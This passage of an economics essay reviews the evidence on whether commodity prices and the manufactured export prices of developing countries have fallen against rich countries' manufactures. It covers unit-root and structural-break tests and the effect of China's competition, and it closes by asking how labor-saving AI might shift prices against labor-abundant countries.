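In *The Real, real price of nonrenewable resources* (2006), Peter Svedberg and John Tilton deflated the price of copper by American consumer prices and found a significant downward trend. Economists widely believe that the consumer price index overstates inflation, so Svedberg and Tilton subtracted one percentage point from its annual increase. The trend then turned upward. Cuddington (2010), in *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities*, re-examined their estimates and argued for fitting the trend to logarithms, and Svedberg and Tilton (2011) credited him with extending their work. Consumer prices include rents and haircuts, so the copper result does not measure the error in the price of manufactures. But it shows that an error of one point a year can reverse a century-long trend.

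In some periods, the MUV may instead understate manufactures prices. From 1914 to 1945 it is often 25% below the index of manufactures prices that Harvey and colleagues used. If their index is more accurate, the Grilli-Yang ratio overstates the relative price of commodities in those years and exaggerates any fall measured from them.

### A longer record and a steeper fall

Paul Cashin and John McDermott of the International Monetary Fund reported a larger decline than Grilli and Yang. Their working paper, *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices* (2001), puts it at 1.3% a year from 1862 to 1999, a figure later authors often quote. The abstract of the published version (2002) gives about 1% a year. Over 137 years, prices would lose 83% of their value at the first rate and 75% at the second. Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt quote the 1.3% rate with a cumulative fall of 75%, which fits the lower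 rate.

The fall is steeper than in the Grilli-Yang index partly because Cashin and McDermott used The Economist's index of industrial commodities, which leaves out food, the group that Grilli and Yang found to have lost least. They also deflated the index by the price level of the whole American economy, which includes services, rather than by the price of manufactures. Services have tended to rise in price faster than factory goods, so cotton or tin can lose value against American output as a whole while holding its value against machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bad News for Pessimists Everywhere* also deflated the same index by American consumer prices, from 1871 to 2010, and found the same pattern. But consumer prices include services too, so the test does not help with the comparison with manufactures that Prebisch and Singer made.

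Cashin and McDermott themselves thought the trend was small compared with the price swings. Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt thought this was an odd way to describe a product losing three-quarters of its value. Both points can hold, because the swings matter for planning next year's budget and the trend matters for choosing what a country should produce in 2050.

### What a change of dates does

Pfaffenzeller and colleagues give yearly values from 1900 to 2003, so the change between any two of those years can be calculated. The figures below use the ordinary Grilli-Yang index without fuels, divided by the MUV.

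| From | To | Total change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1986 | −49% | −0.8% |
| 1900 | 1974 | +9% | +0.1% |
| 1917 | 1986 | −64% | −1.5% |
| 1921 | 1974 | +64% | +0.9% |
| 1900 | 2003 | −55% | −0.8% |
| 1921 | 2003 | −32% | −0.5% |

The measured trend in commodity prices relative to manufactures depends on the start and end years. Commodities were expensive in 1917 and 1974 and cheap in 1921, so an economist writing in 1975 could have started from 1921 and reported that commodities had been gaining on manufactures for half a century. A fitted line is less sensitive to this choice than a comparison of the two end years because it uses all the years between them, which is why Grilli and Yang's trend for 1900–86 is −0.59% a year and not −0.8%. But the line's slope still shifts when the period begins or ends near an extreme.

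How much the end date matters can depend on the deflator. Measured with the MUV, commodities lost 37% of their value between 1900 and 1985, but 49% by 1986. The dollar fell steeply in 1986, which raised the dollar price of European and Japanese manufactures and lifted the MUV by 19%. Measured against American wholesale prices, commodities lost 50% by 1985 and 51% by 1986.

By 2003, primary commodities had lost value against the MUV whichever year from 1900 to 1991 is taken as the starting date. The ratio stood at 59 in 2003, with 1977–79 as 100, and it had been higher in every one of those earlier years. The loss ranges from 5% to 68%, depending on the starting year.

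The ratio fell mostly in two decades, by 33% between 1920 and 1930 and by 38% between 1980 and 1990. Over the other eighty years of the century, it rose by about 5% in total. The average change of −0.8% a year therefore describes almost no decade well, and economists have used tests for unit roots and structural breaks to check whether there was a steady decline.

### The boom of the 2000s and the years since 2020

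Soon after the Grilli-Yang ratio reached its low, commodity prices rose for more than four years, from 2004 to the middle of 2008. Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt call this the most impressive commodity boom in a century for its length, coverage and intensity. Real metal prices reached their highest level in the 145 years of the pair's series. Commodity prices collapsed in the financial crisis of late 2008, but in 2009 they were still high by the standards of the 1980s and 1990s. Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt also calculate that commodities lost 53% between the first two decades of the 20th century and 1998–2003. That comparison runs from the highest stretch of the record to the lowest, so the loss is close to the largest the record could yield. A series that ends in 2009 has a flatter slope than one that ends in 2003.

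Harvey and colleagues, whose data go up to 2014, still found a downward trend from the mid-1940s onward, with the boom included.

Commodity prices jumped again in 2021 and 2022 and then fell. The World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) forecast drops of 7% in both 2025 and 2026, which would make 2026 the fourth straight year of decline. The Bank still expected 2026 prices to be 14% above their 2019 level. Some of those forecasts soon went out of date. In April 2026 the World Bank (2026) expected silver to average $70 an ounce that year, up from the $41 it had forecast six months earlier.

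These figures do not directly continue the Grilli-Yang series. Energy makes up 67% of the World Bank's total index, which leaves out gold and silver, while the Grilli-Yang index includes silver and leaves out fuels. An oil surplus can pull the World Bank's index down even in a year when coffee and copper get more expensive. The forecast rise of 14% since 2019 is also in current dollars, so if the price of manufactures has risen by more than that over the same years, commodities have lost value against them.

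## Why do the same price series give opposite answers?

The price of commodities relative to manufactures fell by about half between 1900 and 2003, mostly in the 1920s and the 1980s. Economists who accept the same yearly figures still disagree about whether there is a downward trend. Much of the disagreement comes from what they assume happens after a shock, a sudden change in price caused by something like a drought, a war or a slump. If the price returns to its old path, a century of data is plenty for measuring a slow decline, but if it stays where the shock left it, a century is much too short.

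### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

A price series with a deterministic trend returns to a steady trend line after each shock. A random walk with drift also has an average yearly change (the drift), but every shock to it is permanent. Suppose a ratio starts at 100 and falls 1% a year, and a slump in year 10 lowers it by another 10%. If the trend is deterministic, the ratio recovers and stands at 77.8 after 25 years, as it would have without the slump. If the ratio follows a random walk with drift, the slump lowers the best forecast for every later year by 10%, to 70.0 for year 25.

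Two equations cover both cases:

ln y(t) = α + β · t + e(t)

e(t) = ρ · e(t − 1) + u(t)

Here y(t) is the relative price in year t, β is the yearly trend, e(t) is the distance from the trend line, u(t) is the new shock, and ρ is the share of last year's distance that remains this year. A shock disappears within a year if ρ = 0. If ρ = 0.74, half of it is gone after a little over two years, and 5% remains after ten. Economists call a series with ρ below one trend-stationary.

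At ρ = 1 nothing fades, and the series has a unit root. Subtracting each year's equation from the next one's then leaves

ln y(t) − ln y(t − 1) = β + u(t)

so the natural estimate of β is the average yearly change. But the yearly changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first, which means that this estimate depends on the two end points alone. An economist who believes in a random walk gets almost nothing from the 85 or 95 years in between, except a measure of how large the shocks usually are.

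### Seventeen years or four hundred

The standard error of an estimated trend is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For T years of data it is

- s · √(12 / (T(T² − 1))) if the series has a deterministic trend and shocks fade within the year;
- s / √T if it is a random walk with drift.

In the first formula, s is the typical distance from the trend line, and in the second it is the typical yearly shock. Economists usually call a trend significant when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. The table gives the standard errors for s = 10%, in percentage points a year.

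| Years of data | Shocks fade | Shocks last |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.50 | 2.43 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

A decline of 1% a year equals two standard errors after 17 years if shocks fade, and after 400 years if they last. Even then, the chance of detecting it is only 50%, because estimates scatter around the true value and half of them fall short of the two-standard-error threshold. An 80% chance of detection requires a decline of about 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 21 years if shocks fade and 784 if they last.

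Price shocks rarely vanish within a year. If a typical new shock is 10% and 74% of it carries over to the next year (ρ = 0.74), a decline of 1% a year reaches two standard errors after roughly 35 to 40 years. A random walk (ρ = 1) requires about ten times as long, and the two are hard to tell apart on a graph.

### What goes wrong with the wrong model

Suppose a ratio has no trend and takes a random step of about 10% each year. After a century it has typically risen or fallen by a factor of 2.7, and a straight line fitted to those hundred years typically has a slope of about 1.1% a year, up or down. But the formula for fading shocks treats each year's deviation from that line as independent, so it gives a standard error of only about 0.09 percentage points. An economist who relies on it will report a significant trend almost nine times out of ten.

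Cuddington, Ludema and Jayasuriya (2002), in *Prebisch-Singer Redux*, reproduced the same error by simulation. They generated ten random walks without drift and fitted a line to each, with the usual correction for deviations that carry over from one year to the next. Nine of the ten fitted trends were significant, six of them downward. Several series also seemed to have cycles and sudden breaks, though the simulation included neither.

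The opposite mistake is to treat a series that returns to its trend as a random walk, which can hide a real trend. Grilli and Yang estimated a decline of 0.59% a year for 1900–86. If that decline were real, with 10% deviations that faded within the year, it would be almost 14 standard errors from zero in the correct test but only about 0.4 in a test built for random walks. An economist using the second test would almost never detect it. If the series is instead a random walk with that drift, even an economist using the correct test would detect the drift less than one time in ten.

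### Testing for a unit root

Economists therefore test whether ρ equals one before they estimate a trend. The usual method, the Dickey-Fuller test, assumes that the series has a unit root (the null hypothesis) and rejects this assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. *Unit roots in real primary commodity prices?* (Winkelried, 2017) combines twelve studies of the Grilli-Yang data in a meta-analysis, and all twelve start from the same null.

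The starting assumption matters because these tests have little power, meaning they often fail to reject a false null hypothesis. At ρ = 0.95, for instance, half of a shock disappears in 13 or 14 years, so a century of data contains only about seven such spans in which to detect the fading. The KPSS test starts instead from the assumption that the series is trend-stationary. Cuddington and colleagues ran both sorts of test on the Grilli-Yang ratio for 1900–98. The Dickey-Fuller sort did not reject its starting assumption of a unit root, and at most settings the KPSS test did not reject its assumption that the series was trend-stationary.

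A structural break, a date at which the level or slope of a series changes, also makes the results harder to interpret. In 1989 the econometrician Pierre Perron showed that a trend-stationary series with one break looks like a random walk in the standard test, because the break never fades. In 1998 Stephen Leybourne, Terence Mills and Paul Newbold showed that a random walk with a break early in the record can look trend-stationary. The biggest drop in the Grilli-Yang ratio came in 1921, early in a record that starts in 1900.

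### One drop and no trend

Cuddington and Urzúa (1989) were the first economists to apply unit-root tests to the Grilli-Yang ratio, in *Trends and Cycles in the Net Barter Terms of Trade*. Using data from 1900 to 1983, they could not reject a unit root, and the drift was not significantly different from zero, whether or not they allowed for a drop in 1921. They then fitted a deterministic trend, whose slope was negative and significant when they ignored the 1921 drop but not significant on either side of the drop when they included it.

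The slope of a trend line can't, on its own, distinguish a steady decline from a single permanent drop. If a ratio stayed flat from 1900 to 1986 except for a permanent fall of 40% in 1921, a straight line fitted to those 87 years would have a slope of −0.6% a year, the figure that Grilli and Yang reported for the actual series. The match doesn't prove that the actual series was flat apart from 1921.

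Cuddington and Urzúa wanted to know whether governments could run stabilization funds, which save export earnings when prices are high and spend them when prices are low. If the low price is permanent, such a fund runs out of money.

Other economists proposed different breaks in the same data, as Cuddington and colleagues recount. Andrew Powell found three downward jumps, in 1921, 1938 and 1975, and no trend between them. Michael Bleaney and David Greenaway started their series in 1925, after the disputed 1921 break, and found a jump in 1980 and no trend. Pier Giorgio Ardeni and Brian Wright used a model with a trend and a cycle, which did not require them to decide whether prices had a unit root. They found a continuing decline of between 0.14% and 1.06% a year, depending on the specification, whether or not they included a break in 1921.

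Cuddington also examined each commodity separately in 1992 and found that none had a break in 1921. This suggests that the break in the average comes partly from the averaging itself. When Cuddington and a co-author used a geometric average instead of the ordinary one, the trend was insignificant under both models.

### Six results from one index

Cuddington and colleagues show the disagreement most clearly by fitting several models to one index, the Grilli-Yang ratio for 1900–98. For the models with breaks, a computer searched for the most likely break dates.

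| Model | Breaks found | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic trend, no breaks | – | Significant decline (5.2 standard errors) |
| Deterministic trend, up to one break | 1946, not significant | Same decline as without a break |
| Deterministic trend, two breaks | 1921 and 1985 | None in any of the three periods |
| Random walk, no breaks | – | Decline not significant (0.8 standard errors) |
| Random walk, one break | 1921 | None before or after |
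| Random walk, two breaks | 1921; 1974 not significant | Possible decline after 1974 |

They report the slope in the first row as 0.3% a year, but their logarithms appear to be to base 10, since the fitted line starts at 2.19 for an index that was somewhat above 100 in 1900. On that scale, a slope of −0.003 is a fall of about 0.7% a year, which is close to Grilli and Yang's figure. The base doesn't change how many standard errors the slope is from zero. After the same conversion, the random-walk version without breaks has a drift of about −0.7% a year, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Its yearly shocks are around 11%, so the 10% in the worked example is realistic.

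That estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 2.5% a year to a rise of 1% a year. The data are not enough to determine the trend, which makes "no trend", as economists often summarize such a result, a less accurate description. The deterministic model and the random walk give similar estimates of the decline but differ in how uncertain those estimates are.

The two random-walk versions with breaks leave out the drop of 1921, which was about 40% in one year on the same conversion. That year accounts for roughly three-quarters of the index's net fall over the century, and without it the average decline is about 0.2% a year. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the average should include 1921. Treating 1921 as a break assumes it was a different kind of event from the other shocks, and an economist who chooses to do that after looking at the graph has partly determined the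 result. The computer search was meant to remove this discretion, but its result depends on the search rule. In the same data, choosing the year in which a break most improves the fit gives 1921, while choosing the year that makes a unit root look least likely gives 1972.

Cuddington and colleagues judged that a random walk with one drop in 1921 and no drift fits best. They acknowledged that the KPSS test supports the opposite conclusion.

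### Looser tests, longer records

If the index misleads, the individual commodities may be more informative. In *Testing for Linear Trend with Application to Relative Primary Commodity Prices*, Kim, Pfaffenzeller and colleagues (2003) examined 24 relative prices with tests that allow for persistent shocks. They found few significant trends, many fewer than simple fitted lines suggest. As with the index, this is weaker evidence against a decline than it seems, because such tests often miss a slow trend.

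Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt described the decline as a series of steps. Their data covered 31 commodities from 1865 to 2009, and they too had trouble dating the steps. One test for a single break in the total index put it in 1896, 1900 or 1911, depending on which type of break it allowed. A test for two breaks gave 1928 and 1977, 1919 and 1984, or 1888 and 1909. They settled on 1920 and 1979, partly because those dates fit the severe deflation after the First World War and the US Federal Reserve's sharp interest rate increases in 1979 to stop inflation.

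With those two dates, real commodity prices rose slowly until 1920 and then dropped by about a quarter. Tropical farm products such as coffee, sugar and rubber, which had not gained in the preceding decades, lost about 40%. (Here too the coefficients only make sense as base-10 logarithms. The steps and slopes then add up to roughly the 53% fall that the pair calculated from simple averages, whereas as plain percentages they come to less than a third.) Farm prices then had no clear trend for almost sixty years, while metals slowly recovered their losses. From 1980 to 2003 farm prices fell by about 2% a year, and the decline in metals was not significant.

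Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt also measured persistence directly, with a statistic that approaches zero if every shock eventually fades and stays at one in a pure random walk. For the total index it was 0.60 after five years, 0.44 after ten and 0.29 after fifty. For metals it was still 0.88 after five years. These prices seem to lie between the two textbook models, since most of a shock eventually fades, but only after more than five years.

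An earlier study by the same pair, which they summarize, shows that an exporter can suffer a large, lasting loss even when its commodity's price has no statistical trend. Of 24 commodities, nine had a downward trend, four had an upward one, and eleven had neither a trend nor a drift. But five of those eleven had lost nearly 60% of their value over the century, because the large permanent shocks happened to be downward.

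Another approach is to use a test that works whichever model is true. Such tests usually compute both slope statistics and give more weight to the one that suits the persistence in the data. *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis* (Harvey, Kellard and colleagues, 2010) applied such tests to 25 commodities, with records from the 17th century to the 21st. Eleven had a significant downward trend over all or part of the period, and 14 did not. The paper concluded that long-run decline matters for a substantial share of commodities. This finding is better founded than most earlier ones because it doesn't depend on a unit-root test that may have gone wrong. However, it depends a good deal on counting declines that cover only part of the period, and a search through three and a half centuries has many chances to find a falling stretch.

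*Testing the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis since 1650* (Arezki, Hadri and colleagues, 2014) also used 25 series, some of them reaching back to 1650. It tested the series together as a panel, which gives more statistical power than testing them one at a time, and let the data choose several break dates for each. Once the test allowed for the breaks, all 25 series were stationary, meaning that each price returned to a trend line made of several pieces. Most of the slopes were negative. *Commodity Price Fluctuations*, a set of slides that Hadri, Arezki and colleagues presented in Washington in 2013, adds that the test allows for shocks that hit many commodities at once. Otherwise, 25 prices that crash together in one recession would count as 25 separate pieces of evidence.

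This result need not contradict Cuddington and Urzúa, who could not reject a unit root. The panel test's null hypothesis is stationarity, so both results are failures to reject a null. The flexible breaks also make stationarity easier to satisfy, because a trend line with enough breaks will closely follow any wandering series.

In the same year, Hiroshi Yamada and Gawon Yoon let the trend change slope as often as seemed necessary to fit the data. Only one commodity's price trended downward throughout the record. The others had periods of decline along with flat or rising periods.

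More recent work has moved away from the choice between ρ = 1 and ρ < 1. In *Persistence in Commodity Prices*, Gil-Alana and Font de Villanueva used fractional integration, a family of models in which a number d can lie anywhere between the two cases. At d = 0 shocks fade fast, and at d = 1 they never do. At d = 0.8 the effect of an old shock halves only when the time since it happened grows 32-fold, so it takes generations to fade. In World Bank data for 15 commodity categories from 1960 to 2018, most of the series were highly persistent, and the persistence seems to have increased over time. But the answer again varied with the method. Parametric estimates, which fully specify the short-run behavior of prices, usually pointed to lasting shocks, while semiparametric estimates, which leave that behavior open, often found that shocks eventually faded.

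The standard formulas use a single number, s, for the size of price shocks, but in metal prices that size changes from one era to another. A trend test that assumes constant volatility can therefore mistake a volatile decade for a trend, or a real trend for noise. Addison and Ghoshray (2023) address this problem in *Discerning trends in international metal prices in the presence of non-stationary volatility*.

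### How a decline dissolves into episodes

Each new break shortens the periods over which economists estimate the trend, and slopes estimated over short periods are imprecise. With 10% deviations from the trend that fade within the year, the standard error of the slope is 0.035 percentage points a year over a century, but 0.28 over each of four 25-year periods. A steady decline of 0.5% a year is more than 14 standard errors over the whole century but only 1.8 in each quarter. An economist who tests each period separately could easily report no trend in any of them, though the price had fallen steadily for a hundred years.

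Breaks are sometimes real. When economists fitted a trend to the years before 1921 and projected it forward, later prices fell far outside any reasonable margin of error. A model that leaves out such a break will also give the wrong slope. Search procedures limit the number of false breaks by requiring much stronger evidence for a break at an unknown date than at a known one, but the breaks that remain still make the estimated slope less precise.

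Deciding what a break means for the hypothesis is harder, because a sudden drop in prices can be part of the decline Prebisch described. In his account of the business cycle, raw material prices fall more in each slump than they rise in the boom before it, so they would move down in steps during slumps. The drops after 1920 and after 1979 did come in slumps. An economist who assigns those drops to break terms and then finds no trend in the rest has removed the movements Prebisch was trying to explain. Cuddington and colleagues, whose favored model does this, note that Prebisch and Singer claimed only that the trend would be negative, not that it would be constant.

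The defense is that two or three steps are too few to establish a pattern. If upward and downward steps were equally likely, three downward steps in a row, as Powell found, would occur by chance one time in eight. The commodity boom of 2004–08 may have been a step upward. When Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt allowed for a break in 2003, they found a rising trend in the years that followed, though six observations are weak evidence.

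### What the dispute has settled

Hardly anyone who has worked through these tests still believes that all commodity prices follow the same steady trend. It is also fairly well established that downward trends outnumber upward ones and that price shocks take many years to fade, if they fade at all. For a minister planning ten years ahead, permanent and very slowly fading shocks are much the same, because the loss has to be faced either way.

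Whether the shocks are strictly permanent remains open, and more tests on the same century of data are unlikely to settle the question. The answer makes a great difference to forecasts. In the earlier example of a ratio of 100 with an expected decline of 1% a year and 10% noise, the two-standard-error range after 25 years is about 64 to 95 if shocks fade and about 29 to 211 if they last. If shocks fade, a government can build a development plan around the decline. If they last, the decline is still real, but the uncertainty is much larger than the decline, so the sensible response is to spread the risk over many products.

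A labor-exporting economy therefore cannot tell from its price series alone, within a decade or two, whether a fall is lasting, unless shocks happen to fade quickly. Knowing the cause can help. It was clear without a unit-root test, for example, that the invention of synthetic rubber was permanent. The commodity record does not show whether the prices of labor-intensive exports have behaved in the same way.

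## Did the prices of labor-intensive manufactures fall as well?

By the 1980s, enough developing countries had moved from raw materials into factory goods to test Singer's later argument about types of countries. Sarkar and Singer (1991), in *Manufactured exports of developing countries and their terms of trade since 1965*, tested it with United Nations data. They divided the unit value of developing countries' manufactured exports by that of developed countries' manufactured exports. Economists call this ratio the manufactures terms of trade. It leaves out food, fuel and other raw materials, which a country's overall terms of trade include.

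From 1970 to 1987, the prices of developing countries' manufactured exports fell by about 1% a year relative to the prices of rich countries' manufactures, or 16% in total. *The Fallacy of Composition* (Mayer, 2003), a review of this literature, reports that export volumes grew fast enough to raise the income terms of trade by about 10% a year. At that rate, these exports could buy about five times as many of the rich countries' manufactures in 1987 as in 1970.

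The results for single countries were much less uniform. Of the roughly 30 countries that Sarkar and Singer examined for 1965–85, half had no significant trend, and the rest were a mix of rising and falling trends. *The Manufactures Terms of Trade and Global Value Chains* (Parra-Lancourt, 2021) tabulates negative trends for seven of ten Latin American countries but only two of ten Asian ones. This fits poorly with the view that fast export growth caused the fall, since Asia had the fastest-growing exporters.

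### Copper, currencies and unit values

Athukorala (1993), in *Manufactured Exports from Developing-Countries and Their Terms of Trade*, disputed Sarkar and Singer's result. They had counted refined copper, aluminum and similar metals as manufactures, while most trade economists treat them as primary commodities because their prices depend largely on the price of ore. Metal prices had fallen sharply, and when Athukorala excluded the metals, the decline in the terms of trade virtually disappeared.

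Athukorala also objected to the use of unit values and to the choice of countries. The ratio's denominator covered rich countries' exports to the whole world, though only about a fifth of those exports went to developing countries. The series ended soon after the debt crisis of 1982, which another critic, Michael Bleaney, linked to devaluations in many developing countries.

Sarkar and Singer replied in 1993 with data extended to 1989 and still found a decline of about 1% a year. Allowing for a break in 1982 made no difference, and changes in metal prices did not explain the movement of the ratio. They thought the coverage problem, if anything, hid part of the decline.

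Later work mostly supports them on metals and coverage. Robert Rowthorn found in 1997 that metals mattered because of one unusually large price fall in the early 1970s. From 1975 onward, the ratio declined whether or not metals were included. On coverage, the unit values of the European Union's exports to all countries moved much like those of its exports to developing countries alone. The use of unit values is harder to defend, because they hide a decline when poor countries move to more expensive goods and exaggerate one when rich countries' machines improve.

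The two sides also used different statistical models. Sarkar and Singer fitted a deterministic trend, while Athukorala treated the ratio as a random walk with drift. If yearly shocks are about 3%, a figure chosen because the prices of manufactures swing less than those of commodities, a decline of 1% a year over 17 years is almost seven standard errors from zero in the first model but only 1.4 in the second. Athukorala's finding of no trend therefore does not rule out a fall of 1% a year.

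### What Europe and the United States paid

The economist Alf Maizels and two co-authors compared groups of countries in 1998. They divided the unit value of the manufactures that the European Union imported from each group by the unit value of those it exported, for 1979–94. Mayer summarizes the results:

| Exporters to the European Union | Trend in their manufactures terms of trade |
|---|---|
| United States and Japan | Slight rise |
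| East and South-East Asia | Fall of less than 1% a year |
| Latin America and the Mediterranean | Between the groups above and below |
| Least developed countries, and the African, Caribbean and Pacific group | Fall of about 5% a year |

At 5% a year, a ratio loses more than half its value in 15 years. The order of the groups fits Singer's idea that technology determines who can maintain a good price. Faster productivity growth in the poorest countries might also have explained the order, but UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Report, 2002* (2002) rejects this explanation because output of the goods those countries sold was not growing fast.

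*The Manufactures Terms of Trade of Developing Countries with the United States* (Maizels, 2000) uses price indexes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which adjust for changes in quality, instead of unit values. Developing countries' terms of trade in manufactures with the United States fell significantly in the first half of the 1980s, when the dollar was rising steeply, and had no trend afterward. Those of other developed countries were flat at first and then rose, so the gap between the two groups kept widening.

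This is better price data than any of the earlier studies had, but Maizels's method cannot detect whether a Bangladeshi shirt lost value against an Italian one. The Bureau had separate prices for only a few regions, and only from 1990, so Maizels assumed that the price of a given product moved in the same way wherever it came from. The differences between regions can then come only from what they sold, mostly clothing in one case and cars and machinery in the other.

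### When everyone follows the same advice

Whether an exporter runs into the fallacy of composition depends largely on who else is cutting prices. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's shirt market cuts its price by 10% and wins enough orders from its rivals to sell 50% more shirts. Its revenue rises by 35%. If every exporter cuts its price by 10%, shoppers buy perhaps 8% more shirts, and each exporter's revenue falls by about 3% even though it makes more shirts.

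Textiles and clothing grew from under 10% of Sri Lanka's exports in 1978 to almost 50% in 1998, and their price rose relative to the price of its imports. Athukorala, who reported this in *Manufactured exports and terms of trade of developing countries* (2000), took it as evidence against pessimism about manufactures but warned against generalizing from one country. Sri Lanka had only about 1% of world exports of textiles and clothing, too little to move the price.

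William Cline asked in 1982 what would happen if all developing countries exported as intensively as Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Allowing for each country's size and income, he calculated that developing countries would have supplied 61% of rich countries' manufactured imports in 1976 instead of 17%. He expected tariffs and quotas to stop their share from rising long before it reached that level.

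Critics answered that exporters spend what they earn. When China sells more clothing, it also buys more cotton, machines and aircraft, which raises incomes and prices elsewhere. Countries also move out of labor-intensive goods at different times. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore supplied two-thirds of developing economies' clothing exports in the early 1980s but only about a fifth by the mid-1990s, which left room for South Asia and China. Models of the whole world economy include these effects and give mixed results for developing countries' exports as a whole, though they often confirm the problem for labor-intensive goods. Mayer points out that the standard model assumes buyers respond just as strongly to a price cut when the market is already full of poor countries' clothing, which makes the model unlikely to predict large price falls.

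The objection is also weaker for countries that make the simplest goods. Razmi and Blecker (2008), in *Developing Country Exports of Manufactures*, estimated export demand for 18 developing countries and found that most compete with one another, not with producers in rich countries. Exporters of low-technology goods were the most exposed to the fallacy of composition.

### What China did to its competitors' prices

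China's entry into world markets was the largest test of this idea. Kaplinsky and Santos Paulino (2004), in *Trends in Developing Country Unit Export Prices, 1988-2001*, used detailed customs records of what the European Union imported. They calculated how many product groups fell in dollar price between 1988–89 and 2001–02:

| Exporters | Falling prices, broad product groups | Falling prices, narrow products |
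|---|---|---|
| China | 54% | 32% |
| Low-income countries | 35% | 25% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 16% | 16% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 16% | 13% |
| High-income countries | 6% | 8% |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so a price that stayed the same also fell in real terms. Poorer exporters had a larger share of falling prices among both broad groups and narrow products. For China, the share was much lower among narrow products, which suggests that part of the apparent fall came from changes in the mix of goods within broad groups. Kaplinsky and Santos Paulino considered 13 years too short for reliable trend tests, so they compared averages.

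*The Evolution of Global Manufactures Prices, 1988-2006* (Fu, Kale and Kaplinsky, 2009) reviews conflicting results from other markets. Mary Amiti and Caroline Freund found that the prices of Chinese goods sold to the United States fell by 1.5% a year between 1997 and 2005, while other countries' prices for the same products rose by 0.4% a year. Over eight years, that lowers China's prices by about 14% relative to its competitors'. Christian Broda and David Weinstein found no such gap in Japan after counting Hong Kong, through which many Chinese goods pass, as part of China. When they treated the two separately, Chinese prices fell significantly and Hong Kong's rose.

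A lower Chinese price does not prove that competitors had to cut theirs. *The Impact of China on Low and Middle Income Countries’ Export Prices* (Fu, Kaplinsky and Zhang, 2012) examined China's effect on other exporters' prices, using imports into the European Union, Japan and the United States from 1989 to 2006. Middle-income exporters competed closely with China on price, as did rich countries in low-technology goods. China affected low-income countries through the expansion of the market rather than through price. The pressure on prices weakened over the period, as competition seemed to shift toward quality and variety.

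Prices also don't account for producers that stopped making these goods. *Has China de-industrialised other developing countries?* (Wood and Mayer, 2009) described a common concern that Chinese competition had driven other poor countries out of labor-intensive manufacturing at home and abroad.

UNCTAD estimates that China's terms of trade in manufactures also fell, by more than 10% between 1993 and 2000. The fall was larger in computers and telecommunications equipment than in traditional labor-intensive goods, because China mostly assembled imported parts.

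### Estimates that reach 2014 and 2016

Parra-Lancourt extended the United Nations ratio to 2016 and found it about 50% below its 1980 level and 30% below its 2000 level. The fall since 1980 averaged 1.9% a year, almost twice the rate that Sarkar and Singer reported, but it happened in two periods, the 1980s and the years after 2000. She concludes that the ratio has a unit root, so its losses persist. Her own Dickey-Fuller test rejects a unit root, however, which would mean that the ratio returns to a steadily falling trend.

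Exchange rates explain some of the second fall. Developing countries' unit values were roughly stable after 2000, while those of developed countries rose, most of all in Europe, with a break in 2001 around the introduction of the euro. A stronger euro makes German machines more expensive in dollars, and part of that increase could reverse. Parra-Lancourt also used a more detailed database that starts in 1995 and found that the ratio fell for the least and most skill-intensive manufactures and was flat for those in the middle. Leaving out China made the fall smaller but did not remove it.

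She attributes much of the weakness to the way brands and retailers buy. A few large firms choose among many suppliers, so a factory that lowers its costs has to pass on the saving or lose the order.

Foster McGregor, Sartorello Spinola and Verspagen (2018), in *Developments in manufacturing unit values across countries*, found more favorable results for 2003–14. The least developed countries of Africa and Asia had the largest improvements in their manufacturing terms of trade, while those of the industrialized countries fell. One reason for the difference is that they compared export prices with the prices of each group's own imports, so an African country that buys cheap Chinese phones counts as gaining. They also treated better quality as a real gain.

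For consumer goods, the category closest to clothing, their result is much closer to Sarkar and Singer's. The ratio fell for nearly every group except the industrialized countries of Europe and the Americas. The least developed countries could still buy more with their total exports of consumer goods, because volumes grew faster than prices fell, but the emerging economies of Asia, Africa and the Americas could buy less.

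### How East Asia grew rich while its export prices fell

Growth in the income terms of trade is a weaker answer to Singer than it looks, because it exaggerates the gain from exporting more. UNCTAD notes that extra exports require extra work and, in most poor countries, extra imported materials. Suppose a country exports 100 shirts at $10 each and pays $6 for the imported cloth in each shirt. If the price falls to $9 and it sells 150, revenue rises by 35%, from $1,000 to $1,350. After paying for the cloth, the country keeps $450 instead of $400, a gain of 12.5% for making 50% more shirts.

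The amount an hour of work buys is a better guide. If output per hour rises by 5% a year and the terms of trade fall by 1% a year, an hour of work buys almost twice as much after 17 years. Mayer notes that productivity in South Korea and Taiwan grew much faster in manufacturing than in farming. A 1% annual decline in the terms of trade would therefore have undone only a small part of their progress. Wages there also rose once the reserve of farm workers ran out, as Lewis's model predicts.

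South Korea also shifted its exports toward manufactures and electronics. From 1976 to 1995, its terms of trade in manufactures had no trend against rich countries and improved against other developing countries. Sarkar (2005), in *Rising Manufacture Exports and Terms of Trade*, found that the country's overall terms of trade nevertheless declined between 1967 and 2001, despite the shift in exports. South Korea became rich even though its terms of trade fell.

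The same calculation implies large losses for the poorest exporters to Europe unless their productivity grows quickly. When prices fall by 5% a year, output per hour has to grow by 5.3% a year to keep the purchasing power of an hour's work constant. If it grows by 2%, an hour of work buys 38% less after 15 years. These price declines are the best historical evidence of a loss of income, not just lower prices, but they are measured with unit values from small and changing trade flows.

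The historical record therefore makes it quite plausible that AI could lower the relative price of simple manufactures, but a lower price alone would not be enough to reduce exporters' income. Developing countries as a group sold far more as their prices fell, which, by Viner's reasoning, suggests that their own production costs had fallen. If AI or machines take over the work in importing countries, prices and export volumes could fall together, and exporters would not have the growing sales that supported East Asia.

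Middle-income exporters that competed with China are a closer parallel to the AI case, because the cheaper supply came from outside. The pressure on their prices eased as competition shifted to quality and variety. But China's advantage came partly from a reserve of cheap labor that could run out, and no similar limit keeps the cost of running software from falling.

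## How could labor-saving AI turn prices against labor-abundant countries?

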